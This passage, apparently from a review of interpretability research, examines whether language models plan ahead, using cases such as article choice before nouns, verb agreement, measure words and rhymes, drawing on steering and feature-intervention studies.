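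The instruction-tuned models did much better than the base models on the sentences about how many dogs are left, where the model has to choose between "is" and "are". Hanna and Ameisen think the training text explains both results. A description followed by a noun resembles the ordinary writing that base models learn from, whereas instruction tuning emphasizes arithmetic.

### Steering 23 models from "heart" to "eye"

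Maar and colleagues tested many more models with a simpler method. They used twelve instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the base versions of all but one. The models had to answer short questions with a noun. The nouns formed ten pairs, such as "eye" and "heart", "owl" and "shark", and "office" and "school". Both nouns in a pair name the same kind of thing, but one takes "an" and the other takes "a". The researchers steered the models in both directions for each pair.

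For each candidate noun, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote 30 questions that strongly suggest it. The researchers kept a question only if at least two of three fairly small models answered it correctly. They used 13 questions per noun to work out how to steer and 5 to test the steering. Each pair of nouns also had 7 neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" for "elephant" and "whale". Every prompt began with two worked examples, with the answers "a bicycle" and "an airplane".

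To steer a model from "heart" toward "eye", they computed a vector from its activations on the two sets of 13 questions:

**s** = 1.5 × (average activation for "eye" − average activation for "heart")

They added **s** to the residual stream at one token and one layer, then let the model answer. For each model they tried three tokens (the last word of the question, the question mark and the line break after it) across the middle 80% of layers, and reported the combination that worked best. The best token in most models was the last word. Reporting the best of many combinations makes the effect look somewhat larger than it would at a token and layer chosen in advance.

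The change comes several tokens before the article, with the line break and "Answer:" in between, but it still affected the article. In all 23 models, steering questions about hearts toward "eye" increased the use of "an" and decreased the use of "a", and steering in the opposite direction had the opposite effect.

The nouns changed too, but less completely. Steering toward "eye" worked quite well on the neutral questions, but on the suggestive ones it produced "eye" far less often than questions about eyes normally do. This makes sense, because when a question strongly suggests "heart", the model can still read the words that suggest it after the steered token. On neutral questions, the instruction-tuned models responded more strongly than the base models, which Maar and colleagues take as a sign that instruction tuning strengthens planning. They saw no clear pattern on suggestive questions.

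It is less certain that a representation of "eye" caused the "an". The vector contains whatever distinguishes questions about eyes from questions about hearts, which includes the topic of seeing as well as the likely answer. A model that had learned to associate that topic with "an", without representing any noun, would also change its article when the vector was added. Maar and colleagues also counted answers that contained "a" or "an" anywhere, without checking whether the article came before the target noun. Hanna and Ameisen came closer to isolating the cause by changing features for the noun itself, but only in five models.

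### One billion parameters or 14 billion?

A small model can respond to steering and still never choose "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives "an" a probability of 10% when the question is about hearts and 30% after steering toward "eye", and gives "a" the rest. If the program draws its answers at random according to these probabilities, steering makes "an" three times as common. But if the program always takes the most likely token, the model never writes "an", because "a" is still at 70%, and its recall is zero.

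Maar and colleagues measured the change in how often each article appears. Hanna and Ameisen measured whether the model chooses the right article, so when "an" is correct, the model must give it a higher probability than "a". The expected answer can therefore influence the article in a model with 1 billion parameters, while a model several times larger still gets many articles wrong. Maar and colleagues found weaker signs of planning in their smaller models and consider this consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's results.

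The prompts probably widened the gap. Maar and colleagues showed each model one example with "a" and one with "an", and chose questions that small models could answer. Hanna and Ameisen showed a single random example from a dataset in which about three quarters of the nouns take "a". A small model that already leans toward "a" would get more help from Maar and colleagues' prompts.

Small models can also predict "an" correctly in ordinary text. For their experiments on sound, Kim and Lee selected Wikipedia examples that include 50,000 per model in which the model correctly ranked "an" first, even for Gemma-3-1B. Because these 50,000 are all successes, they don't give a recall rate, but they do show that a model with 1 billion parameters can get "an" right in many places.

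The apparent size threshold for rhyme also depends on the measure used. In Ma and Rui's experiments, probes at the line break improved steadily with model size in all three families, but swapping the activations there had a large effect in only one model.

### Why "an" takes more evidence

More English words begin with consonant sounds than with vowel sounds, so "a" is the better guess when a model has no information about the next word. About four in five of the tokens that Kim and Lee classified by article take "a". A model that defaults to "a" is wrong only when the noun takes "an", so it needs information about the noun mainly to override that default.

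Even an ideal predictor would show this asymmetry if it were unsure of the noun. Suppose it gives the expected noun a probability *p*, and the remaining probability goes to other nouns, one in five of which takes "an". If the expected noun takes "an", then

P(an) = *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)

This exceeds one half only if *p* is above 0.375. If the expected noun takes "a", the first term disappears and "an" has a probability of at most 0.2. A predictor that gave "accountant" a probability of 0.3 in one sentence and "banker" the same probability in another would choose "a" both times, which is correct for "banker" but wrong for "accountant".

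A steady rise in the recall of "an" could thus partly reflect larger models being surer of the noun, without any change in how the noun affects the article. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that small models fail because they don't know the noun, since they often name the expected one when given the right article. But the article itself makes the noun easier to predict. In the example, the probability of "accountant" is 0.3 before the article and rises to 0.3 / 0.44, or 68%, after "an". The sentences about dogs are better evidence for Hanna and Ameisen's view. Small models give the right number in these sentences even after the wrong verb, so they work out the answer but fail to use it when they choose the verb.

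The default toward "a" would also explain why changing the noun's features in Qwen-3 affected almost only "an", and it may partly explain why GPT-2 so seldom ranked "an" first. The default may persist in models well above 14 billion parameters, since steering the 70-billion-parameter Llama turned "an" into "a" more easily than "a" into "an".

The 23-model experiment may be consistent with the Qwen-3 result, in which features for nouns like "banker" had almost no effect on "a". Steering toward "heart" did make "a" more common, but the steering vector also subtracts the average activation for "eye". Removing the reason to write "an" could be enough to restore the default "a", even if nothing about "heart" favored "a".

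Hanna and Ameisen chose the example at the start of each prompt at random, so their data would allow a further check of whether a default toward "a" causes the asymmetry. If it does, the models should write "an" more often after an example with "an" than after one with "a".

### Does training discourage looking ahead?

Small models miss out on the reduction in training penalty that comes from predicting the article well. One reason may be that the reduction is small. In the earlier example with four nouns, looking ahead reduced surprisal on the article by about half a bit. If one token in forty were an indefinite article (an invented figure), that would average about 0.0125 bits per token. The smallest GPT-2 has an average surprisal of about 4.7 bits per token, so the reduction would be about 0.3%.

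Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is also hard to learn. The model has to represent the coming noun and then work back from it to the article, and the second step doesn't help with rhymes or verbs, which need steps of their own. They expect a model to learn this only after it has used up simpler ways of improving its predictions. A larger model would learn this sooner because it has room for more special-purpose circuits.

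They also hypothesize that ordinary training weakens the pressure to plan because it always supplies the correct article. Suppose a training text reads "is an accountant" and the model gives "a" a higher probability than "an". Training penalizes that prediction, but the model makes its next prediction from the real text, which contains "an", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Researchers call this training method teacher forcing.

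Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed how teacher forcing can keep a model from learning to look ahead at all. They used a puzzle in which several paths lead outward from a central starting point and only one reaches a given goal. The model receives the starting point, the goal and a list of all the links, and has to write out the right path step by step. The easy way to find that path is to trace it back from the goal to the center.

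During training, though, the model sees the correct path up to the step it has to predict. After the first step, each point on the path has only one link leading outward, so the model can look up that link and ignore the goal. Only the first step requires looking ahead. Because the model can predict the later steps with this shortcut, it doesn't learn from them how to find the whole path, and the first step becomes very hard to learn. Both a transformer and Mamba, a different type of network, failed on new puzzles of the same kind they had trained on. In some settings, the failure went away when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the model to predict several future tokens without showing it the correct ones in between.

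Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a model may never learn to predict the crucial token. This is a different problem from errors that accumulate while a model is writing. A model with a 1% chance of error at each token would make at least one mistake in 200 tokens about 87% of the time, even if it had learned to plan well. *Looking beyond the next token* adds that the two problems can compound, because a model that hasn't learned the crucial token gets it wrong in use and then has to continue from an error it never saw in training.

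Teacher forcing is a much milder problem for articles than for the puzzle. Seeing "an" narrows down the next word but doesn't reveal the noun, so the model still has to learn from "financial records" that the noun is probably "accountant". It needs that same knowledge one token earlier to choose the article. Training also penalizes errors on the article itself, which directly teaches the model to use that knowledge there. Teacher forcing could slow the development of this ability, but it can't block it as it blocks the first step of the puzzle, and the 14-billion-parameter model did learn to choose "an" when trained this way.

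Rofin and colleagues provide some evidence that models can learn to look ahead without much training pressure specifically to do so. They trained linear maps to predict tokens further ahead from the activations of Google's Gemma 2, then checked which of the model's features the maps relied on. The more a feature came from pre-caching, the less useful it tended to be for predicting later tokens, while features learned for predicting the immediate next token were more useful. They infer that the model can look ahead mostly because predicting one token takes much the same information as predicting the next few.

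If teacher forcing does hinder planning, models should plan better after training on text they have written themselves. Hanna and Ameisen suggest this for reinforcement learning in which a model writes its own answers and receives a reward for the result, because a poorly chosen word can then lead to a worse answer and a lower reward. The benefit for articles could be slight. A model that writes "a" and then "bookkeeper" has produced a good sentence, and few reward schemes would score it lower than one with "an accountant".

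Comparing base and instruction-tuned models doesn't answer the question either. The two studies' results conflict, and neither study isolates the effect of letting a model learn from its own mistakes, because instruction tuning changes many things at once, including the kind of text a model sees.

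## How common is such anticipation across words, languages and distances?

Most of the evidence that language models fit a word to a later one comes from sentences that researchers wrote or selected for the purpose. Hanna and Ameisen, Kim and Lee, Maar and colleagues, and Ma and Rui don't report how often this happens in ordinary text. They cover a few constructions that differ in language, in the kind of word that has to fit, and in how far ahead the later word is. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond grammar and poetry and searches for planning circuits in Gemma-2 2B when it writes code.

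### What a count over ordinary text would have to measure

Ma and Rui come closest to measuring how common such anticipation is, in a test on the Pile that they ran as a comparison for their rhyme experiments. They trained probes on 1,000 passages to predict the token that a model would write several steps later. In the largest model of each of the three model families, accuracy fell with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did about as well as a guess based only on how common each token is.

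Kim and Lee also used ordinary text from Wikipedia for their comparison with random tokens. They applied their map to the model's state just before a randomly chosen token to predict the token after the chosen one. The correct token was among the map's top five predictions in 37% of cases for an Italian model and 57% for a French one. But they again kept only examples that the model predicted correctly, so the rates for unfiltered text are probably lower.

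Neither test measures planning, because a model's activations can contain information about a later word that the model doesn't use. A count of how often models plan would have to start from places where an earlier word depends on a later one. The choice between "a" and "an" always depends on a later word, while "the" is spelled the same before every noun. At each of these places, a researcher would have to change the model's representation of the later word and check whether both words change. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic rule could help find that representation if it used the word the model goes on to write instead of the expected noun from a dataset. The sample would also need to include places where the model is unsure or wrong.

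The answer would still depend on how large an effect the researcher required and what they counted as fitting. If weakening "accountant" lowers the probability of "an" from 60% to 55%, the noun has some influence, but few people would say that it determined the article. Nearly every word also makes some later words more likely than others. For example, "in the" is more likely to be followed by "night" than by "quickly". A loose definition of fitting would therefore include most of the text, while a strict one would include only grammatical agreement.

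### "Is" or "are" before a number

Choosing between "is" and "are" can pose a similar problem to choosing between "a" and "an". In "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the next word has to be "is" if the answer is 1 and "are" otherwise. Hanna and Ameisen generated 360 such examples from the numbers 1 to 9 and ten kinds of animal. That total is consistent with using every pair of different numbers once with each animal, in which case only 80 examples call for "is". "Are" is therefore a good default, as "a" is for articles.

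Every Qwen-3 model did well on "are". On "is", the two smallest models failed, the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, and the models with 8 billion parameters or more got every case right. The 8-billion-parameter model often misses "an", however. It may do better on "is" because thousands of nouns take "an" but only the number 1 takes "is", so once the model has worked out the answer, it needs just one link, from 1 to "is".

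In the circuits, features for the number 1 activate features that raise the score of "is". Features for 2 and 3 are less common, and those for larger numbers are rarer still. Hanna and Ameisen can't tell whether the model represents small numbers in a special way or whether the transcoders missed the features for larger ones.

They also zeroed and amplified the number's features, as they had done with nouns. Zeroing generally made the right verb less likely and amplifying made it more likely, but only when the answer was 1. Sentences with that answer also had the most planning features and were the only ones that any model got wrong. So, as with "a", these interventions don't show that the number led to "are".

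### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

In Spanish, the definite article depends on the gender of the noun. A description of a sea animal with eight tentacles should lead to "el pulpo" (the octopus). Claude 4 Sonnet again generated the descriptions, and Hanna and Ameisen filtered them by hand. Of the 411 descriptions, 223 call for the masculine "el" and 188 for the feminine "la". Recall of "el" was high at every model size, though never perfect. Recall of "la" rose with model size but never exceeded 0.6.

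Zeroing or amplifying the planning features had little effect, mainly because the models had so few of them. Those that Hanna and Ameisen found tended to respond to the English word, such as "octopus". English nouns have no grammatical gender, so the model also has to retrieve the gender of the Spanish noun "pulpo" to choose between "el" and "la".

This is weak evidence about Spanish in general. Hanna and Ameisen point out that Qwen-3 is not very capable outside English and Chinese, and a model trained on more Spanish might do much better. The wording of the prompts could also have affected the results. The description of the octopus opens with "El animal" because "animal" is masculine, so the same wording for an animal with a feminine name would put the wrong article in the prompt.

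Chinese is a fairer test for Qwen-3. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The right one depends on the noun, so horses take *pǐ* and birds take *zhī*. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that break off before the measure word. One implies horses by describing four knights riding four of something, and another implies a bird by describing someone who hears singing from a cage and looks inside.

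The circuits had features for the expected noun, such as "bird" or "painting". To test them, the researchers turned down the features for one sentence's noun and turned up those for another's. If "bird" replaces "horse" in the sentence about the knights, the model should write *zhī*, the measure word for "bird". Across all the combinations, the models wrote the other sentence's measure word in 20% of cases at the smallest model size and 52% at the largest.

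This is a better test of backward planning than zeroing or amplifying the right noun, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to make the model produce the measure word that goes with a specific wrong noun. But Hanna and Ameisen used only ten sentences, which they chose because at least the larger models already gave the expected measure words. The intervention's 52% success rate therefore doesn't indicate how often Qwen-3 plans a measure word in normal Chinese text.

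The path from noun to measure word also differs somewhat from the path to "an". When the researchers blocked later features from responding, the swap kept about half of its effect, whereas in the same test on articles little consistent effect remained. They think some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that a feature for the noun raises the measure word's score directly. The circuits fit this explanation, since they often contain features that promote measure words in general, but many of the ten measure words have no feature of their own.

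### French and Italian articles

Kim and Lee repeated their forecasting and steering experiments in French and Italian, using the 7-billion-parameter models Lucie for French and Minerva for Italian. In both languages, the article comes before the noun and its form depends on the sound of the next word. French has "le livre" and "la maison", but "l'école", because "école" begins with a vowel. Italian has "un libro" but "uno studente". Both Italian nouns begin with a consonant, so a model needs a finer distinction than vowel versus consonant.

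| | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Next word among the map's top five | 94.8% | 91.4% |
| Same measure for random tokens | 57.0% | 36.9% |
| Switched from "le" or "la" to "l'", or from "un" to "uno" | 71.1% | 67.2% |
| Switched the other way | 78.7% | 65.4% |

The forecasts are as accurate as in English, but steering switches the article somewhat less often than in the small English models. In both languages, the forecast is already accurate in the middle of the network, while steering has a strong effect only in the last few layers. The steering results are open to the same doubt as in English, because the steered direction may partly represent the article itself.

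These results may not conflict with the weak result for Spanish, because the experiments differed. Kim and Lee used models made for each language and tested only cases in which the model had already chosen the right article, while Hanna and Ameisen counted failures too. The French experiment also treated "le" and "la" as one class, so it didn't test whether the model anticipates gender. A fair comparison would test one model on both kinds of choice and include its mistakes.

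Kim and Lee also studied Korean and Turkish, where endings come after the word that determines their form. The Korean object marker is *-eul* after a consonant, as in *chaeg-eul* ("book"), and *-reul* after a vowel, as in *sagwa-reul* ("apple"). In Turkish, the ending for "at" or "in" depends on the preceding vowel, so "at home" is *evde* but "at school" is *okulda*. When Kim and Lee strengthened or weakened the relevant sound direction in invented tokens, the models switched endings accordingly.

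So the models use sound in these languages too, but they don't have to anticipate anything. By the time a model chooses between *-eul* and *-reul*, it has already written the noun and can look it up through attention. These two cases support the claim that models generalize about how words sound, but they don't show how often models look ahead.

### Rhymes

In the constructions so far, the word that determines the choice comes right after it. A rhyming word is further away, on average about eight tokens after the line break in Ma and Rui's couplets. A model can write most of the second line and then look for a rhyme, or it can pick the rhyme early and write a line that leads up to it.

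Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses possible rhymes before writing a line of verse. In the example Maar and colleagues recount, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed to suit the new ending. The researchers could also make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme.

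Haiku may not always plan the word that ends a line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that injecting a word's feature at the line break made the line end in that word in 70% of 25 randomly sampled poems. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their transcoder missed some or the model doesn't always plan. Both the model and the transcoder are private, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment exactly.

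Qwen-3 works differently. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. It followed a line ending in "stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The circuit for this couplet shows little sign of planning for most of the second line. Shortly before the end, features that activate near a line ending make the model attend back to "stayed" and retrieve the features for its sound.

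The end of the first line does determine the rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced its rhyme features with those of another couplet, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But these features could simply represent the sound of the word just read, stored for later use. That would be closer to pre-caching than to planning a particular word.

The words in between changed too, but the changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then had the steered model fill it in. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both. By their definition, the models plan rhymes forward but hardly ever backward.

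Maar and colleagues came to a more favorable conclusion. In all 23 of the models they studied, the start of the second line led to the right rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line. Lines that the researchers had steered toward another rhyme led to that rhyme nearly as often.

The two results may be compatible if models prepare for a rhyme only in the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carry most of the information about the rhyme in the four couplets that Maar and colleagues analyzed, and they usually matter only toward the end of the line. In one couplet, steering changed "every trick" to "sun and rain". Such a change would be enough to beat chance in Maar and colleagues' test, but Hanna and Ameisen's test might miss it because they were already pushing the model toward the new rhyme when it filled in the last word.

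Open models also seem to plan a rhyming sound more than a specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models to end a line in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse. This changed the chosen word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than steering between different rhymes had.

Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku's plan at the line break, but that position matters in only a few of the open models. Ma and Rui found a large effect there only in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, the rhyme depends on the last word of the first line up to about layer 30 and on the line break after that. Five attention heads carry nearly all of this information from the word to the line break. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma2 9B can also be steered at the line break. In the other models, they had to intervene at the last word.

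Jacopin tested the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a rhyme word's feature at the line break in Gemma 2 2B made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme six words later. In another test, Jacopin replaced all the model's activations at the line break with those from a poem that ended on a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to that rhyme, compared with 4 without the change.

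An earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), presented a similar steering experiment as a replication of the Haiku result, but a note in its revised version corrects this. The position where steering worked was the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme word, so the experiment changed the next word and involved no planning.

These negative results rule out a strong plan at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, but not other forms of rhyme planning. The last word of the first line was still in the prompt, so the model could take the rhyme from there. Maar and colleagues found that steering this word works even in models with 1 billion parameters, though poorly in some.

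### Short phrases such as "in the night"

Anticipation may also span a short phrase, which is longer than the step from an article to its noun but shorter than a line of rhyming verse. In a few of the 14-billion-parameter model's couplets, Hanna and Ameisen noticed a feature for the rhyming word that was active before the model wrote the words leading up to it. One couplet ended in "in the night", and a feature that promotes "night" seemed to help produce the whole phrase.

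The researchers tested such features by amplifying them while the models continued short fragments from TinyStories. An output counted as a full success if it contained the word, stayed coherent up to it, and had other words adapted to fit it. Claude judged the coherence, and the researchers judged the adaptation by hand in a sample of 100 outputs per model.

At most 10% of outputs met all three criteria, even in the 14-billion-parameter model. Some outputs do look like planning. In a story about a girl named Mia, steering toward "night" made the model write that she saw a cat "in the night", and steering toward "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". In other cases, the word appeared where it didn't belong or didn't appear at all. The results also depended on how strongly the researchers amplified the feature.

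The larger models adapted the surrounding words more often. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this is an early form of a mechanism that larger models might use more reliably, but they say they are rather uncertain. The successful outputs are mostly familiar phrases, which a model might store whole. Hanna and Ameisen considered the same objection for "an accountant", and it is harder to dismiss here.

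Distance therefore seems to make a large difference. The 14-billion-parameter model handles "an" and "is" well when the later word comes next. It seldom prepares a phrase of two or three words, and does little to prepare a whole line for its rhyme. But these tasks differ in more than distance. An article has two forms and a clear rule for choosing between them, whereas many words could lead up to "night". A cleaner test would keep the rule the same and put more words between the choice and the word that decides it.

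### One mechanism or several

In both English and Chinese, the circuits start with features for the later word, which seem to be the ordinary features a model uses whenever that word is relevant. The next step depends on the construction. "Accountant" activates features for "an", and the number 1 activates features for "is". "Bird" can partly raise the score of its measure word by itself. A rhyme needs attention heads that attend to the previous line.

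Hanna and Ameisen conclude that a model learns these abilities piecemeal. How soon it learns each one depends on the model's size, the task's complexity, and how much the task contributes to the training loss. "An" is very common in English text, so even a modest model reduces its loss by predicting it correctly. Couplets are rare, and a small model may not have the capacity to learn both.

The order in which the abilities appear fits this explanation. The 8-billion-parameter model has mastered "is" but not "an", and the 14-billion-parameter model has mastered both but still does poorly on "la". Training also affects the abilities differently, since instruction-tuned models are better at "is" and base models are slightly better at "an".

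But a single general mechanism could produce a similar pattern if some tasks are harder than others. However well a model plans, it can't choose "la" if it hasn't learned the noun's gender. Evidence from inside the network is more useful here. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when a model answers a question with a noun. Another head seems important for that task. They call implicit planning universal, but they also report that the circuits for the two tasks differ.

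Jacopin likewise found no overlap between the heads that recurred in a rhyming task and the ten most important heads for recalling facts. This is only weak evidence about planning given the later correction, since the rhyming task involved the very next word.

The evidence suggests that models learn this anticipation case by case. They reuse their representations of words but seem to need a separate link from the later word to each kind of earlier word. Some separation is unavoidable, because a feature that promotes "an" is no use for choosing "is". It is unclear whether learning one link makes the next easier to learn. Researchers could test this by training a model further on Chinese measure words alone and checking whether it also gets better at "an". Until they do, a model's success with "an" is a poor guide to whether it plans in other cases.

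## Is the expected noun a commitment or a weighted guess?

A representation of "accountant" can help produce "an" whether the model has settled on that noun or merely ranks it above a few others. But the model can't privately pick one of two suitable nouns at random and then match the article to it, as a person could. Given the same text, the network computes the same activations at "is" every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, and chance enters only when the program draws a token. If a model writes "an accountant" in 50 of 100 runs and "a bookkeeper" in 30, its activations at "is" are still the same in all 100, so they can't contain a decision for "accountant" in some runs and for "bookkeeper" in others.

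Commitment can therefore only mean that one noun dominates the model's activations, even when another would fit the sentence almost as well, and that this noun persists in them after the model writes the article.

If the expected noun is a weighted guess, the probability of "an" should equal the combined probability of the nouns that take it. This equality can't distinguish a guess from a commitment, because it holds for any model that never writes "a accountant" or "an bookkeeper". Such a model can write "accountant" only after "an", so a committed model that gave "an" a probability of 99% would also write a noun that takes "an" 99% of the time.

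The noun probabilities have to be measured with a different prompt, such as the same sentence ending in "is our", because "our" doesn't change with the sound of the next word. If the nouns that take "an" together have 60% of the probability there, and "an" also has about 60% in the original sentence, the article looks like a weighted guess. If "an" has 99%, one noun has determined the article almost alone.

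Next-token training gives a reason to expect a weighted guess. When "an" is right six times in ten, a model that gave it 99% would average 2.67 bits of surprisal on the article, compared with 0.97 for the ideal predictor, because it would be badly wrong in the other four cases. Training that rewards whole answers doesn't impose this penalty, so commitment is more plausible in models that have had a lot of that training.

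### Forcing the wrong article

Researchers can test whether a model still writes the expected noun when they choose the article themselves. Hanna and Ameisen added either the right or the wrong article to their descriptions of professions and objects, then checked whether the next word from Qwen-3 models was the expected noun.

A model forced to write "a" should switch to "bookkeeper" if its expected noun was a weighted guess, but should still write "accountant" if it was a commitment. Direct association is compatible with either noun, because the model would work out the noun only after the article, from the description and the article together.

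Models above 4 billion parameters wrote the expected noun more than 80% of the time when given the right article. The best models still wrote it 30% to 40% of the time when given the wrong one. That is far above chance, which is close to zero when any word could follow. It happened with both nouns that take "a" and nouns that take "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that these models sometimes plan so strongly for a noun that they write it even when it clashes with the article.

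But a weighted guess can produce the same clash. Real texts contain a few mistakes, so a good predictor never rules out "a accountant" completely. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a noun *w* after an article is proportional to the product of two numbers:

P(*w* | article) ∝ P(*w*) × P(article | *w*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that writers use the wrong article one time in 100. If "accountant" starts with a probability of 99% and "bookkeeper" with 0.5%, multiplying each by the chance of writing "a" before that noun gives 0.0099 for "accountant" and about 0.005 for "bookkeeper", so "accountant" is still twice as likely after "a". If they start at 90% and 5%, the products are 0.009 and about 0.05, and "bookkeeper" is more than five times as likely. A weighted guess therefore keeps the expected noun only when it was nearly certain. Most of the descriptions strongly suggest one noun, so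 the 30% to 40% could be the share of prompts in which that noun was nearly certain. Sorting the results by how likely each noun was before the article would test this.

The test may also miss some cases where the model keeps its expected noun. A model committed to "accountant" could add an adjective to keep the phrase grammatical and write "a certified accountant", but a test that checks only the next word would count "certified" as a failure.

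A more basic problem is that the model can still read "financial records" after it writes the article. If it then writes "accountant", it may have kept the noun from the previous step or worked it out again.

### When the model writes "there are 1 dog"

The sentences about how many dogs are left show that a model can write the right word after a wrong verb without having planned that word. Given the right verb, every Qwen-3 model wrote the right number. Given the wrong verb, the smaller models were still nearly perfect, and wrote things like "there are 1 dog". The smallest models never wrote "is" when they chose the verb themselves, so the number had no visible influence on their verb. They evidently compute the number when they have to write it, and the verb before it has little effect on the result.

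The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, by contrast, became much less accurate after the wrong verb. After a wrong "is", they tended to write "1" regardless of the correct answer to the subtraction. These models are among those that choose the verb perfectly on their own, so if planning meant commitment, they should have been the most likely to keep the number.

Bayes' rule could explain this. A model that has learned how rarely people write "is" before a plural number may assign a higher probability to an arithmetic error than to a grammatical one. Suppose 3 is the right answer and has a probability of 99%, while 1 has 0.5%. If writers put "is" before "3" only once in 1,000 times but always before "1", multiplying each answer's probability by how often "is" precedes it gives about 0.001 for "3" and 0.005 for "1". After "is", the model would therefore write "1", even though 3 was far more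 probable beforehand. Hanna and Ameisen don't identify the cause and say only that the larger models seem more sensitive to agreement.

The 8-billion-parameter model best fits the description of commitment. It always chooses "is" correctly, and it keeps the right number when someone forces the wrong verb, but it could be recomputing the number from the start of the sentence. The base models, with up to 14 billion parameters, also kept the number after the wrong verb, but they never became reliable at choosing "is". So a model can keep the later word without using it to choose the earlier one, and vice versa.

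In the verb experiment by Maar and colleagues, adding "is" by hand never made Gemma3 27B switch from "3" to "1". Despite its size, it behaved more like the small Qwen models. Maar and colleagues asked directly how many keys were left, whereas Hanna and Ameisen told the model to repeat a sentence and complete it. An explicit question may make a model less likely to change the number.

Steering Gemma from 3 toward 1 sometimes changed both words. The average rates were 9.4% for "is" and 9.0% for "1", compared with 93% and 58% on the question about keys.

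These averages seem to depend largely on the question about keys. Maar and colleagues used 40 questions for each answer and apparently kept ten of each for testing. If the question about keys was one of the ten, it alone contributes 9.3 of the 9.4 percentage points for "is" but only 5.8 of the 9.0 for "1". The other nine questions would then have produced "1" occasionally but almost never "is", so when the number changed, the verb usually didn't change with it. Even on the question about keys, at least 35% of the answers had "is" without "1".

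Steering in the opposite direction often changed the verb but never the number. In this model the number is hard to change, but the verb doesn't depend on it tightly enough for the number to count as a commitment.

Subtraction is also a poor test for telling a weighted guess from a commitment. A subtraction problem has one right answer, and a model that can subtract gives that answer nearly all the probability, so the two look almost the same.

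### Looking for more than one noun inside the model

Another approach is to count the nouns represented in the activations at "is". Kim and Lee's map estimates the word after the article from the state before it. It might seem suited to this task because they trained it to match the model's whole probability distribution, not just the top word.

However, that distribution comes from the position after the article. In the example with four nouns, the map's target after "an" is 83% "accountant" and 17% "auditor", with nothing for "bookkeeper". The state at "is" may well contain "bookkeeper", but the map is trained to leave it out. The map could show several nouns that take the same article, though Kim and Lee scored it only on whether the actual word was among its top five. To look for nouns that take the other article, they could train the map on an average of the distributions after "a" and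 after "an", weighted by the probability of each article. The target would then be the original 50%, 10%, 30% and 10%.

An Anthropic paper from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a tool that doesn't have this limitation. The Jacobian lens ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the current activation would, in an average context, push the model to write that token now or later. To build it, the researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream at one layer and position *t* changes the final layer at the same or a later position *t′*, and averaged over a thousand texts:

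*J* = average of ∂*h*_final(*t′*) / ∂*h*(*t*), for *t′* ≥ *t*

Multiplying an activation by *J* and applying the model's usual scoring step gives the ranking. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can pick up a word that the model isn't about to write.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They read the lens just before the name. For ten candidate answers in each of 14 categories, the ranking in the lens largely matched the ranking in the model's output, and the match improved in later layers. So the activations held a ranking that included candidates the model didn't name, as a weighted guess requires. The answer was the next token, though, and the researchers point out that the lens should by design have some relation to what the model writes. At "is", the noun is one token further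 away, after the article.

In another passage, Claude had to count the characters in each line. After a line of 40 characters, the lens showed "forty" together with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". The model may represent several counts at once, or it may represent a single imprecise count that appears as several numbers because neighboring numbers probably have similar directions.

Poetry provides some evidence for each view. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, so at least two candidates were available before the line began. In the newer study, the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme after "The soldier marched into the night," and Claude wrote about "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending became "morning light", so an earlier word changed too. One planned word clearly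 had a strong influence, but the experiment doesn't show how active "light" was before the swap.

If someone read the lens at "is" in the sentence about financial records, a list with "accountant" far ahead of the rest would suggest commitment, and a list that also contained "bookkeeper" would suggest a weighted guess. An empty list would prove little, because some of what a model does doesn't show up in the lens. For example, when Claude continued a passage and broke its lines at about the right width, the lens showed no numbers, though the model must have kept some track of length. Choosing an article may be similarly automatic. The basic lens also covers only single-token words, which may exclude "bookkeeper".

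### What experiments with readers found

Psychologists used "a" and "an" to study this question in people long before anyone asked it about language models. In *Probabilistic word pre-activation during language comprehension inferred from electrical brain activity*, DeLong, Urbach and Kutas (2005) had people read sentences such as "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly a kite" one word at a time. Some sentences had "an airplane" in place of "a kite". "A" and "an" mean the same thing, so if readers have more difficulty with "an" than with "a" here, they must already expect a word that takes "a".

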